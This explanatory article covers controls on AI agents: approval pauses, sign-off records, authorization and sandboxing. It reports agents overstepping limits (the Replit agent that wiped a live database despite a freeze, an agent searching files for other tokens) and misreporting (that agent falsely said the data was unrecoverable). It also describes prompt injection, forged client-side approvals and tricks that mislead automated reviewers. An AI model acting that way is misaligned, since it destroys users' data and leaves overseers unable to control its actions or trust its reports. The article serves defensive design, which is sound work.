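# Approval, Sign-off, Authorization and Sandboxing in AI Agent Systems

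## Four controls on what an agent does

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that acts on the model's output. When a chatbot only answers questions, a person decides what to do with the text. An agent's requests are carried out by other programs, so a mistake can move money, delete files or overwrite records before anyone has read the request. Several controls can apply before a request takes effect. A person or a second program may approve it. The system may record that someone approved it. A policy may allow or forbid the action depending on the user behind it. The machine that runs the agent's code may be set up without access to the files, networks and passwords that a harmful action would need.

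People who build these systems use the words for these controls loosely. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a paper on agents for scientific computing, uses the heading "Authorization" for its confirmation prompts, in which the agent proposes an action and waits for the user's yes or no. The lecture slides for UT Austin's *Authorization you build* use the same word for a whole sequence, from a prepared request through human approval to a receipt. Both uses make some sense, because an organisation can give its permission through a prompt. But the user at the keyboard may say yes without having permission to spend the firm's money, and a system that stores only the yes cannot check for that permission.

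### From tool call to effect

The model outputs tool calls, and the developer's application runs them. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the usual cycle. The application sends the model a conversation and a list of tools, each with a name and a schema (a description of the inputs that the tool takes). To call a tool, the model includes in its reply a structured block with the tool's name and arguments. The application reads that block, runs the operation, such as a database query or a file write, and returns the output in its next message. The model receives the schema and the output, but not the code that runs the operation. The cycle repeats until the model stops for a reason other than a tool call, usually because it has finished its answer.

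That structured request is a *tool call*. The *runtime* is the software around the model that receives tool calls, applies rules to them, pauses for approval and runs the tools. The *effect* of a call is the change it makes in the world, including whatever the programs it starts do. For example, a call that runs a project's test suite is one short command, but its effect includes everything the test scripts do.

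A control placed between a tool call and the running of the tool can still refuse the call. That place is called an *enforcement point*. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) build their account on it in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. They assume that models are unreliable, but not necessarily malicious, so they treat a model's output as only one input to a permission decision that the surrounding system has to make.

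The developer does not always control the gap between a tool call and its execution. Anthropic runs web search, code execution and a few other tools on its own servers, and the result usually exists before the developer's application sees the call. Vercel's *Tool Approvals*, which documents an approval feature in a toolkit for building agents, excludes such tools from the feature. Ordinary program code can also bypass a control. In an example from UT Austin, a script calls a university's grading system directly, without a tool call, so no permission rule for tool calls applies. Evaluating a control therefore starts with checking whether the action passes through it.

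The model also doesn't need to hold the passwords and keys that its tools use. For deployments with high security needs, Anthropic suggests a proxy, a program outside the agent's environment that adds the key to each outgoing request, so the agent never sees it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a working version for git, the tool programmers use to store and share code. The git program inside the agent's environment holds only a limited credential. The proxy checks that credential and the content of the request (for instance, that it sends code only to the configured branch), then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

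This arrangement keeps the secret from leaking through the model, but it protects much less against improper requests from the model. If the proxy attached the token to every request it received, the model could do nearly everything the token permits without ever seeing it. The check on the content of each request limits this misuse.

### An invented example: invoice 118

Suppose a clerk uses an accounts assistant through a web page and asks it to pay invoice 118, a 480-euro bill from a known supplier. The firm lets the clerk release payments of up to 500 euros, and larger sums need the finance manager. The assistant's server holds the bank credential, and neither the model nor the clerk's browser receives it.

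When nothing goes wrong, the model looks up the invoice and emits a tool call to pay that supplier 480 euros. The server shows the clerk the proposed payment, the clerk presses "approve", the server compares the amount with the clerk's limit, and the order goes to the bank. Almost any design would handle this case correctly. If the amount in the call were 4,800 euros instead, the outcome would depend on which controls the firm had built, and on whether it was relying on one control to do the job of another.

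### The question each control answers

*Approval* is a reviewer's decision that a proposed call may go ahead. The reviewer can be a person or another agent. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes approval requests that go to the user by default and a setting that sends eligible ones to a reviewing agent instead. In the invoice case, the clerk's click is the approval. It shows that the clerk accepted the call, but not whether the clerk was entitled to accept it.

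A *sign-off record* is stored evidence that a named party reviewed or accepted something at a given time. An approval doesn't always leave such a record. Codex can export a log entry for every tool decision, showing the outcome and whether it came from the user or the configuration, but OpenAI turns this export off by default, so an agent can pause for approval without exporting any trace of it. The UT Austin slides specify a more detailed approval record, with a fingerprint of the exact request, the approver's authenticated identity, and the times of issue and expiry. After the action, the system adds a receipt that lists the predicted effects alongside the observed ones.

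*Authorization* is an enforced decision that a given actor may cause a given effect on a given resource. The *principal* is the person, service or agent whose identity the decision is based on. Surapani and colleagues separate authorization from authentication, which establishes who someone is, and from access control, the machinery that expresses and enforces the rules. For example, a valid login proves a clerk's identity but doesn't give the clerk a finance manager's permissions. UT Austin distinguishes authorization from approval with two questions, "May this actor request this effect?" for authorization and "Did a human accept this exact effect?" for approval. Its sample code checks the policy question first, so a forbidden request fails even if somebody has approved it.

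Vercel's documentation contains a payment rule similar to the invoice case that combines authorization and approval. The rule denies the payment if the user is not an administrator, requires manual approval if the amount exceeds 1,000, and lets an administrator's smaller payments run. The role check is authorization. The threshold determines only when approval is needed, and the rule does not specify who must give it. That is adequate for a documentation sample, but at the firm with invoice 118, approval above 500 euros must come from the finance manager, and the server must verify that it did.

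*Environmental confinement*, usually called sandboxing, is a set of technical limits on the files, networks, processes and credentials that running code can reach. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* distinguishes sandboxing from permission rules in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent's software evaluates permission rules before a command runs, largely from the command's text. The operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process and every process it starts, so the limits still apply when a permitted command does more than its name suggests. Anthropic classes its automated reviewer as a control on single actions, not as an isolation boundary.

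Sandboxes also have a limitation, which is that they do not check whether a permitted action is correct. In UT Austin's phrase, the kernel (the core of the operating system) "cannot tell a right grade from a wrong one". *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) makes the same argument about spending limits and lists of permitted recipients, which sandboxes do not enforce. Uchibeke works for a company with an authorization product to promote, but the argument does not depend on his word, because at the network level an order to the bank for 480 euros and one for 4,800 are the same permitted connection.

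| Control | Question | Who decides | Where enforced | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Did a reviewer accept this call? | A person, or a program in a person's place | In the runtime, which holds the call until an answer arrives | Before the tool runs |
| Sign-off record | What evidence of that decision remains? | Nobody: software writes down a decision made elsewhere | Nowhere by itself; it sits in a log or database | Written at the decision, useful when someone checks it |
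| Authorization | May this actor cause this effect? | Whoever sets the policy, in advance; software applies it | At an enforcement point such as the server that holds the credential | At each call, before the effect |
| Confinement | What can the running code reach? | Whoever configures the environment | In the operating system, the container or virtual machine, or a network proxy | While the code runs |

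Unlike the other controls in this table, a sign-off record is kept for auditors and doesn't block any action by itself. But if a server requires a valid record before it will act, the record also serves as a credential, which gives people a reason to forge it.

### Where the trouble comes from

Things go wrong in five ways that matter here, and a control that works well against one can be useless against another.

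The most familiar problem is a model that makes a mistake or does more than the user would allow. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest matching name and tried to delete it. In another, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Anthropic distinguishes honest mistakes, where the agent misjudges what an action will affect, from overeagerness, where it understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow. It also lists misaligned models that pursue their own goals, though it reported that it had not seen this in practice at the time. These distinctions make little difference for a control outside the model, because in every case the user did not want the call. The accounts assistant might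 misread 480 as 4,800, or it might find two more unpaid invoices from the same supplier and pay those too without being asked.

UT Austin's main case is of this kind. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit was on the ninth day of building an application for SaaStr, a business community for software firms. The user had repeatedly ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent ran a destructive command on the live database and wiped the records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies. It then reported that the data could not be recovered, but the restore worked. The slides list what was missing, and all four controls are covered. The freeze was only an instruction, with no policy check in code to reject the command. One credential gave access to both the test system and the live one. No person saw the exact command before it ran. The only record of events was the agent's own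 account, which was wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

A model can also go wrong by following instructions that someone has planted in a web page, a file or a tool's output, as though they came from its user. This is usually called *prompt injection*. Surapani and colleagues classify it as a form of the "confused deputy", an old computer security problem in which a program with legitimate authority ends up using it for a party that has none. Suppose someone adds a line to the document for invoice 118 claiming that the supplier has changed banks. The resulting payment is still for 480 euros and still carries the supplier's name, so the clerk's limit does not block it. Only checking the account number against details the firm already holds would stop it.

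An *untrusted client* is a browser, app or script that sends the server messages its operator can alter. According to Vercel, the server in its toolkit's standard chat set-up keeps no memory of the conversation between requests. It rebuilds the conversation each time from the messages the client sends, so the client controls the history, including past approvals. The server for invoice 118 could therefore receive an approval it never asked for. A better model would not prevent this, because the client's operator, not the model, alters the message.

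Human review also fails when the reviewer does not look at what they are approving. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The exact figure deserves some caution, because Anthropic was arguing for an automated replacement for human review and the testers were not working on their own projects. Still, the rate is low enough that nobody should count on a reviewer to notice an error such as an extra zero.

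The last source of trouble is approval by someone who lacks the authority to give it, which is easy to overlook when everything else works correctly. In this example, the supplier really is owed 4,800 euros. The model gets the amount right, the browser relays messages accurately, and the clerk reads the request carefully before approving it, but the clerk isn't authorized to release that sum. Neither clearer prompts nor a tamper-proof record of the click would help. The server has to check that the person who approved the payment is allowed to release that amount.

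### Four cryptographic terms

A *digest* is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from any piece of data. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces a 256-bit digest, and changing 480 to 481 in a payment request produces an unrelated one. An *HMAC* is a keyed signature computed from the data and a secret key, so only someone with the key can produce or check it. Vercel's toolkit can use one to recognise approval requests that its own server issued. Anyone who can check an HMAC can also make one, so it proves little to an outsider. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) acknowledges this limit in the receipts of an earlier system by Kodathala. A *public-key signature* is made with a private key and checked with a public one, so anyone with the public key can check a signature but not produce one. A *nonce* is a one-time number that the server marks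 as used when it first receives it, so a copy of an old approval fails. UT Austin's sample approval carries a nonce and also expires after fifteen minutes.

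## How the approval pause works and how often reviewers catch mistakes

An approval pause splits one tool call across two runs of the agent. In the first run, the model proposes the call and the runtime stops before executing it. After a reviewer approves or refuses the call, the runtime starts the second run and either executes the call or reports the refusal to the model. Several toolkits implement the pause in much the same way. Whether it stops a mistake depends on the reviewer, and several studies from 2026 measure how often reviewers notice mistakes.

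### One call through the pause

Suppose the accounts assistant runs on the AI SDK, a toolkit whose approval feature Vercel documents. By default, the SDK runs a tool as soon as the model calls it. To change that, the developer attaches a rule to the payment tool. The rule, either a fixed setting or a function that checks the amount and recipient, returns one of four statuses.

| Status | What the runtime does | Who decides |
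|---|---|---|
| not-applicable (the default) | Runs the tool and adds no approval data | Nobody |
| approved | Records an automatic approval, then runs the tool | The developer's rule |
| denied | Records an automatic denial and returns a denied result to the model | The developer's rule |
| user-approval | Emits a request and waits for an explicit answer | The user, or an approval system that the developer connects |

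Only "user-approval" causes a pause. The payment goes out under both "approved" and "not-applicable", but the runtime records them differently. An "approved" log entry can therefore mean that a line of code returned a constant and nobody looked at the payment. The AI SDK flags automatic decisions, but an auditor has to know to check for the flag.

For invoice 118, the rule returns "user-approval", and the first run ends with an approval request, which has its own ID, instead of a payment result. The clerk's web page shows the proposed payment with two buttons, and clicking one produces a response containing that ID, a yes or a no, and perhaps a reason. The application adds the response to the list of messages and calls the agent again with the whole list. If the clerk approved the payment, the payment tool runs during this second call; otherwise, the model receives the denial and has to continue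 without a result.

After a refusal, the model can still propose the same payment again. Vercel suggests instructing the model not to retry a refused call. That helps prevent repeated requests, but a refusal alone doesn't show what the reviewer objected to. A clerk might refuse a payment of 4,800 euros because the amount has an extra zero and needs correcting, or because the supplier looks suspicious and shouldn't be paid at all. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about such decisions. They recommend that permission systems let users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach.

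The documentation for another toolkit, TanStack's *Approval Flow Processing Architecture*, describes this sequence as an interrupt-and-resume protocol and adds rules for some awkward cases. If the model proposes several tool calls at once, the client sends all the user's answers together, and the server validates all of them before it executes any call. The client rejects ordinary chat messages while an approval request is unanswered, so that the user can't start a second line of conversation while a payment in the first is still awaiting approval.

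### Where the call waits

Approvals can take seconds or weeks, and the length of the wait largely determines how a developer should build the pause.

The simplest design is a callback, a function inside the running agent that returns once the person has answered. Cloudflare's guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* uses callbacks when an outside tool server needs input from the user partway through a request. These exchanges typically finish within minutes. A plain callback keeps the pending question in one process's memory, so a restart loses it.

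With saved run state, no process has to wait for the approval. The first run ends, and the application keeps what it needs to rebuild the paused call, which in the AI SDK sequence above is the list of messages. TanStack's basic mode needs no server storage because the browser sends the history back, but this also lets whoever controls the browser edit that history. TanStack warns that this mode can't guarantee recovery after a restart or that a call runs exactly once. Running a call twice is harmless for a search query but not for a payment.

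Cloudflare also offers a version that keeps the state on the server. In Code Mode, the model writes a short program that calls several tools. When the program reaches a tool that needs approval, the runtime records the method and its arguments and stops the program. After approval, the runtime restarts the program from the top. Calls that had already finished return their results from a log instead of running again, the approved call executes, and the program continues. If the program had paid two small invoices before it reached the one that needed approval, the log keeps the firm from paying them twice.

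A durable workflow stores the whole task as a job that can wait for months without keeping an agent running. Cloudflare's sample code for an expense claim waits up to seven days, and a companion example sends a reminder after four hours and escalates after 24. Another sample requires several approvers and rejects a second approval from the same user ID.

| Design | Where the pending call is | Typical wait | What can go wrong |
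|---|---|---|---|
| Callback | Memory of the running process | Minutes | A restart loses the question |
| Saved run state | Message history or a log on the server | As long as the state exists | Someone alters the state, or the call runs twice |
| Durable workflow | The hosting platform's storage | Days to months | The facts change before the answer arrives |

The last problem is that circumstances can change during any long wait. A colleague might pay invoice 118 by hand on the fourth day, before the finance manager approves it on the sixth. The server should look up the invoice again after the approval and before the payment.

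### What the pause assumes

The approval pause is well suited to catching a model's unintended actions because a reviewer judges the proposed action before it takes effect. For example, a clerk can refuse a payment of 4,800 euros without knowing why the model got the amount wrong.

A reviewer can also know things that nobody wrote into a policy, and so recognise a problem that nobody anticipated. A spending limit that stops the 4,800-euro payment doesn't stop a duplicate 480-euro payment for an invoice the firm settled last week, but the clerk may remember settling it.

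For the pause to be effective, everything except the model has to work correctly. The runtime has to hold the call, the screen has to show the call that will actually run, the answer has to come from the reviewer, and the saved state has to come back unaltered. The reviewer also has to read the request, which is the assumption researchers have tested most directly.

### The 1,053-tester study

Anthropic recruited testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment created only for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. Auto mode, the automated classifier that Anthropic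 was preparing to make the default, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier had allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands, and 110 got past both. In this setting, requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

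The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is usually called *approval fatigue*, in which people who answer many prompts stop paying close attention to them. Some of the drop could instead reflect which testers reached the later prompts. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random, and testers who click quickly would tend to reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and more often.

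The 17% is arguably the more worrying number. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five out of six dangerous commands, which fatigue within the session can't explain. Showing fewer prompts may help, but these results give no reason to expect that to be enough.

The test environment and Anthropic's interest in the product change are both reasons not to apply the 13.6% to a real workplace. Testers who assume that the environment is disposable have little reason to refuse anything in it, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", and a classifier probably handles those better than the ordinary-looking mistakes that agents make, such as deleting the wrong person's job.

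A block rate also leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and found that it blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

Even allowing generously for the artificial setting, the study is strong evidence that showing people a prompt does not ensure they pay attention to it. It is much weaker evidence about how a database administrator would respond to a command to be run on her own database.

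### What approval rates can and can't show

Outside the experiment, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account of auto mode, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic interprets the gap as a sign that people approve single prompts by reflex but think about plans.

A high approval rate may plausibly reflect boredom, but a careful reviewer would also approve most requests if nearly all of them were harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests it received in internal use, a rate that boredom can't explain. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design. The 39% figure therefore shows that users read plans closely enough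 to disagree with them, but not that they would notice a harmful step.

Anthropic compared real sessions rather than using an artificial setting. In May and June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to the use of their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a business's live production database. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

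Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't mean that one in sixteen manually approved sessions ends in serious damage. They also don't isolate the effect of the reviewer, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic had earlier warned that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have kept manual approval for work in which an agent can reach a production database, so the manual group would show more severe harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well. If the flagging pipeline picked up harmless sessions more readily in auto mode than in manual mode, that would also lower auto mode's percentage without any gain in safety. Anthropic published neither the number of sessions nor an adjustment for the type of task.

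The production data come from real work and are consistent with the experiment. They support the claim that auto mode did no worse than typical manual approval, but they don't establish that it prevented more than half of the serious harm. That would require a comparison between similar tasks.

### Independent studies of reviewers

Researchers without an approval product to sell have found similar lapses, mostly with smaller samples or with self-reports.

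In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. For individual types, the share giving those answers ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet or outside services.

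In the survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Reviewing code seems to be a separate habit from reviewing actions, and some harmful actions leave no trace in the code. For example, a developer could read every line an agent wrote without learning that it also sent a password file to an outside server.

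Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. This probably doesn't mean that awareness makes people careless, since people who hand more to agents may hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts, and the adjustment may not capture all of that. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix approvals through training.

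Surveyed developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what changed) were less likely to approve destructive commands, changes to production settings, or access to secrets and private data without close review. Diffs may help by giving reviewers something concrete to check, but the survey can't show whether reading diffs makes developers more careful or whether careful developers are more likely to read them. All the survey answers are also self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

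*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) directly observed 36 participants using an agent to write short Python functions. In some tasks the agent's code contained a flaw that the automatic checks didn't catch, and participants had been told in the instructions that those checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed the flaw in 28 of these 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 failures with a confidence rating, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the review worked. Time spent was a better guide, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the flaw and 5.8 on those where they missed it.

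This experiment tested how well people reviewed finished code, not permission prompts, so its success rate of about 39% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%. Participants had minutes to review the code, whereas people usually spend seconds on a prompt, and judging the agent's work was part of their task. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden flaws and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

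Participants seemed to review more carefully after a visible failure, but only briefly. When a task with a hidden flaw came directly after one in which the agent had obviously failed, they caught 12 of 24 flaws. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the pattern holds, it is a particular problem for approval prompts, because reviewers see long runs of harmless requests between the dangerous ones.

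*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment by Yan, comes closer to testing how people approve everyday actions. Its 113 participants supervised an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day of email, calendar and travel. One group allowed or denied each action, a second answered only when the assistant was unsure whether an action fitted the request, and a third wrote standing rules in advance. According to the summary by Salerno and colleagues, the group that wrote rules blocked less overreach than either of the other groups, and participants had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they came up.

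Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats a reviewer's attention as a finite resource that every request depletes. On this view, a rule that sends harmless requests to a person reduces safety as well as taking time, because each one leaves less attention for the next. An attacker could also exploit the rule by flooding the reviewer with requests before sending the harmful one. Turan's results come from a model, not from measurements of people, but the decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is the kind of pattern Turan assumes.

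### Software as the reviewer

If people approve nearly everything, a developer can hand the decision to another program. Anthropic's auto mode does this with a classifier, a separate model that checks proposed actions before they run. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, skip the classifier, and so do edits inside the user's project. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through it.

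The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a fast yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. In Anthropic's tests, it flagged 8.5% of harmless calls. The second stage reasons about the flagged calls at more length, which reduces false alarms to 0.4% but lets more dangerous actions through. The full system missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent going beyond what its user wanted, often because the classifier treated the user's words as consent to more than the user meant. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

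OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes this Codex mode as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The coding agent keeps its sandbox limits on files and network access. When it needs to cross one of those limits, a second Codex agent approves or denies the request instead of the user. Routine actions inside the sandbox get no review.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7, and after four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, so only three questions reached the user. On test cases that OpenAI constructed, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions. It denied 99.3% of actions prompted by planted instructions in three attack categories, and 90.2% when the test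 also included other attacks, such as deleting or tampering with data. OpenAI attributes the additional misses mainly to actions that weren't serious enough to deny.

Anthropic and OpenAI give their reviewers different information. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and it removes tool outputs, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. OpenAI includes relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning. OpenAI's reviewer can therefore check whether a file that the agent wants to delete is the temporary file the agent created earlier, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written. Anthropic's classifier doesn't see that text, but it also lacks the context that tool outputs provide. For example, if the user never named a particular job, the classifier can't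 tell whether the agent looked up the job's ID or invented it.

An automated reviewer's accuracy depends heavily on how obvious the danger is. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts, in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target or the level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe ones. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Among the actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

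That is far from the 89% in Anthropic's tester study. The version was older, and Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's earlier figures to the type of task. But ambiguous requests are common in real work. For example, "Pay the outstanding invoices" is ambiguous if the firm has a dispute with a supplier. No human reviewers took the same test, so the result doesn't show that people would have done better.

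Anthropic commissioned a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to compare its auto mode directly with OpenAI's Auto-review. The company ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The comparison is a limited test of the reviewers. Anthropic also reports that the average success rate against its latest models was only 0.09% with no reviewer, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of their result. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 19.03% in Full Access mode, but that mode removes the sandbox limits as well as the review, so the improvement to 5.83% can't be credited to the reviewer alone. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

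### What is lost when no person decides

When a user writes "cancel my job" and two jobs have similar names, only the user knows for certain which one they meant. A classifier can't reliably work it out from the conversation, but it can block the call and have the agent ask. If the classifier guesses instead, the user finds out only after the agent has acted.

An automated reviewer also lacks the authority that some approvals need. No matter how accurate a classifier is, it can't replace the finance manager in approving a payment above 500 euros, because the firm wants a person who can answer for the decision later. Cloudflare lists regulatory requirements for human approval among the reasons to build a pause.

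A model may not be an independent check on another model, because a trick that fools one may fool the other. An attacker who finds a working trick can also reuse it against every customer with the same reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that both human and automated attackers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. A human reviewer at the same boundary would also miss damage inside the sandbox.

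For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. People in one study caught only one dangerous command in seven, but the advice still makes sense if reviews are rare, concern systems that the reviewer knows and is responsible for, and leave enough time to read. An organisation can check whether its own reviews meet these conditions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them, and rotating people between tasks before their attention fades. The firm with invoice 118 could put a false invoice in the finance manager's queue every few weeks, with payment disabled, and count how many she refuses.

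## Approvals an untrusted client can forge

Planting false invoices in the finance manager's queue tests whether she reads what she approves, but not whether the server receives her real answer. In many web applications, the approval travels through a browser, and whoever operates the browser can change what it sends. A server that accepts those messages without verifying them can run a call that no reviewer approved and that the model may never have proposed.

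### Why the client holds the conversation

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the application has to send the whole conversation at every turn. In the AI SDK's standard chat set-up, the browser stores it. This is convenient because any copy of the server can handle any turn, the developer needs no database, and abandoned conversations leave nothing to clean up.

The arrangement does little harm in ordinary chat, where a user who edits an old answer before sending it back changes only what the model reads about the user's own conversation. But when the agent pauses for approval, the proposed payment, the approval request and the clerk's answer all go into the same history, and the server uses that history to decide whether to pay.

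The design error is accepting a record as evidence of consent when the client it is supposed to restrain can write that record. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, because encryption only stops outsiders from altering messages in transit, and the client is one of the two endpoints. A login doesn't help much either, because it identifies the user who sent the record without verifying that the record is true.

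### The AI SDK fix of June 2026

The AI SDK had this flaw until June 2026. According to NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@7.0.0-canary.170*, a copy of the maintainers' release note, the server rebuilt approved calls from the client's messages and executed them without rechecking the arguments against the tool's schema or reapplying the approval policy. A client could therefore forge an approved call with arguments of its choice, and the server would run it.

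If the client returned the call unchanged, the second run didn't need the missing checks, because the first run had already made them when the model proposed the call. The code for the second run relied on this but didn't verify that the returned call matched the one sent out. A clerk at the firm with invoice 118 could have made the server pay 4,800 euros by returning a call that the model never proposed.

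The maintainers fixed both the pre-release version 7 and the stable version 6, whose release note appears in NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@6.0.202*. The server now validates the returned arguments against the tool's schema and rechecks whether the call needs approval. If the developer has configured a secret, it also verifies a signature.

Some schemas transform their input, for instance by converting text to a number. Vercel says that for these schemas, the SDK's fresh check transforms the original input again and compares the result with what the user approved. The SDK never substitutes a different value for the approved one.

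The schema check rejects a payment with no recipient, but a well-formed payment of 4,800 euros passes. In the policy check, the server refuses the payment if the developer's rule forbids it outright, whatever approval the client has sent. But if the rule returns "user-approval", the server looks for an approval and finds one in the history that the client wrote. Vercel acknowledges that without a signature, a client can still bypass human approval this way if the arguments fit the schema.

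The maintainers also had to fix the same trust error in WorkflowAgent, the SDK's separate agent for long-running tasks, which used its own copy of the code that collects approvals. With two copies, a fix to one can leave the other vulnerable. The June release replaced the copy with shared functions.

A later release, described in NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@7.0.19*, dealt with the names and IDs that the client supplies. JavaScript objects inherit built-in properties, such as "constructor". When the SDK looked up a tool under such a name, it could find the built-in property instead of nothing. According to comments in the source code, as displayed by the package-scanning company Socket, this would silently skip the check on the arguments. No real payment tool has such a name, so the practical danger was probably small. Still, developers can easily validate a message's contents and forget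 that its names and IDs come from the same sender.

### How the optional signature works

With a secret configured, the server attaches an HMAC to every approval request. Vercel lists the tool name, the tool call ID and the arguments as the things it covers. The code that Socket displays also includes the ID of the approval request. In symbols:

```
d = SHA-256(x)
s = HMAC(K; a, c, t, d)
```

Here *K* is the secret, *a* the approval ID, *c* the tool call ID, *t* the tool name, *x* the arguments and *s* the signature. The SDK first writes the arguments in a standard order, so "amount, recipient" and "recipient, amount" give the same digest *d*.

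Suppose the model proposes to pay 480 euros to the supplier of invoice 118, and the policy requires the clerk's approval. The server creates an approval ID, computes the signature *s*, and sends the request and signature to the clerk's browser. The secret stays on the server. When the clerk presses "approve", the browser sends back the whole history, including the request, its signature and the answer.

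The server then recomputes the signature from the approval ID, call ID, tool name and arguments in the returned history. If someone changed 480 to 4,800, the digest changes and the signatures no longer match. If someone invented the whole request, it has no valid signature. In both cases the server rejects the approval before the tool runs. If the signatures match, the server still runs the schema and policy checks.

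The first version of the formula joined the signed fields with line breaks, although some of the fields could themselves contain a line break. If the separator were a slash, for example, the pair "A/B" and "C" and the pair "A" and "B/C" would both become "A/B/C". A signature for one set of fields could therefore verify for a different set, according to NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@7.0.36*. The maintainers fixed this in July 2026 with a format that marks the boundaries between fields unambiguously. To avoid breaking pending approvals during an upgrade, the server still accepts signatures in the old format, but only if no field contains a line break.

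Signing is optional, and the setting is still labeled "experimental". Without a secret, the SDK accepts unsigned approvals as it did before. A developer who installs the June fix and changes nothing else gets the fresh checks on arguments and policy, but no protection against an invented request that is well-formed. Vercel recommends turning on signing for applications that spend money. Every copy of the server needs the same secret, because one may sign a request and another verify it.

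### What a valid signature proves

The server computes the signature before the clerk answers, so the signature can't depend on the answer. A valid signature shows that a server holding the secret asked for approval of this exact call, but not that anyone approved it.

None of the four signed fields records a decision or an approver. In Vercel's sample code, the answer has no signature of its own. When an approval moves from "requested" to "responded", the SDK keeps the request's signature unchanged. Vercel's release announcement, *AI SDK 7*, claims only that signing prevents tampering with the arguments between the request and the resumption.

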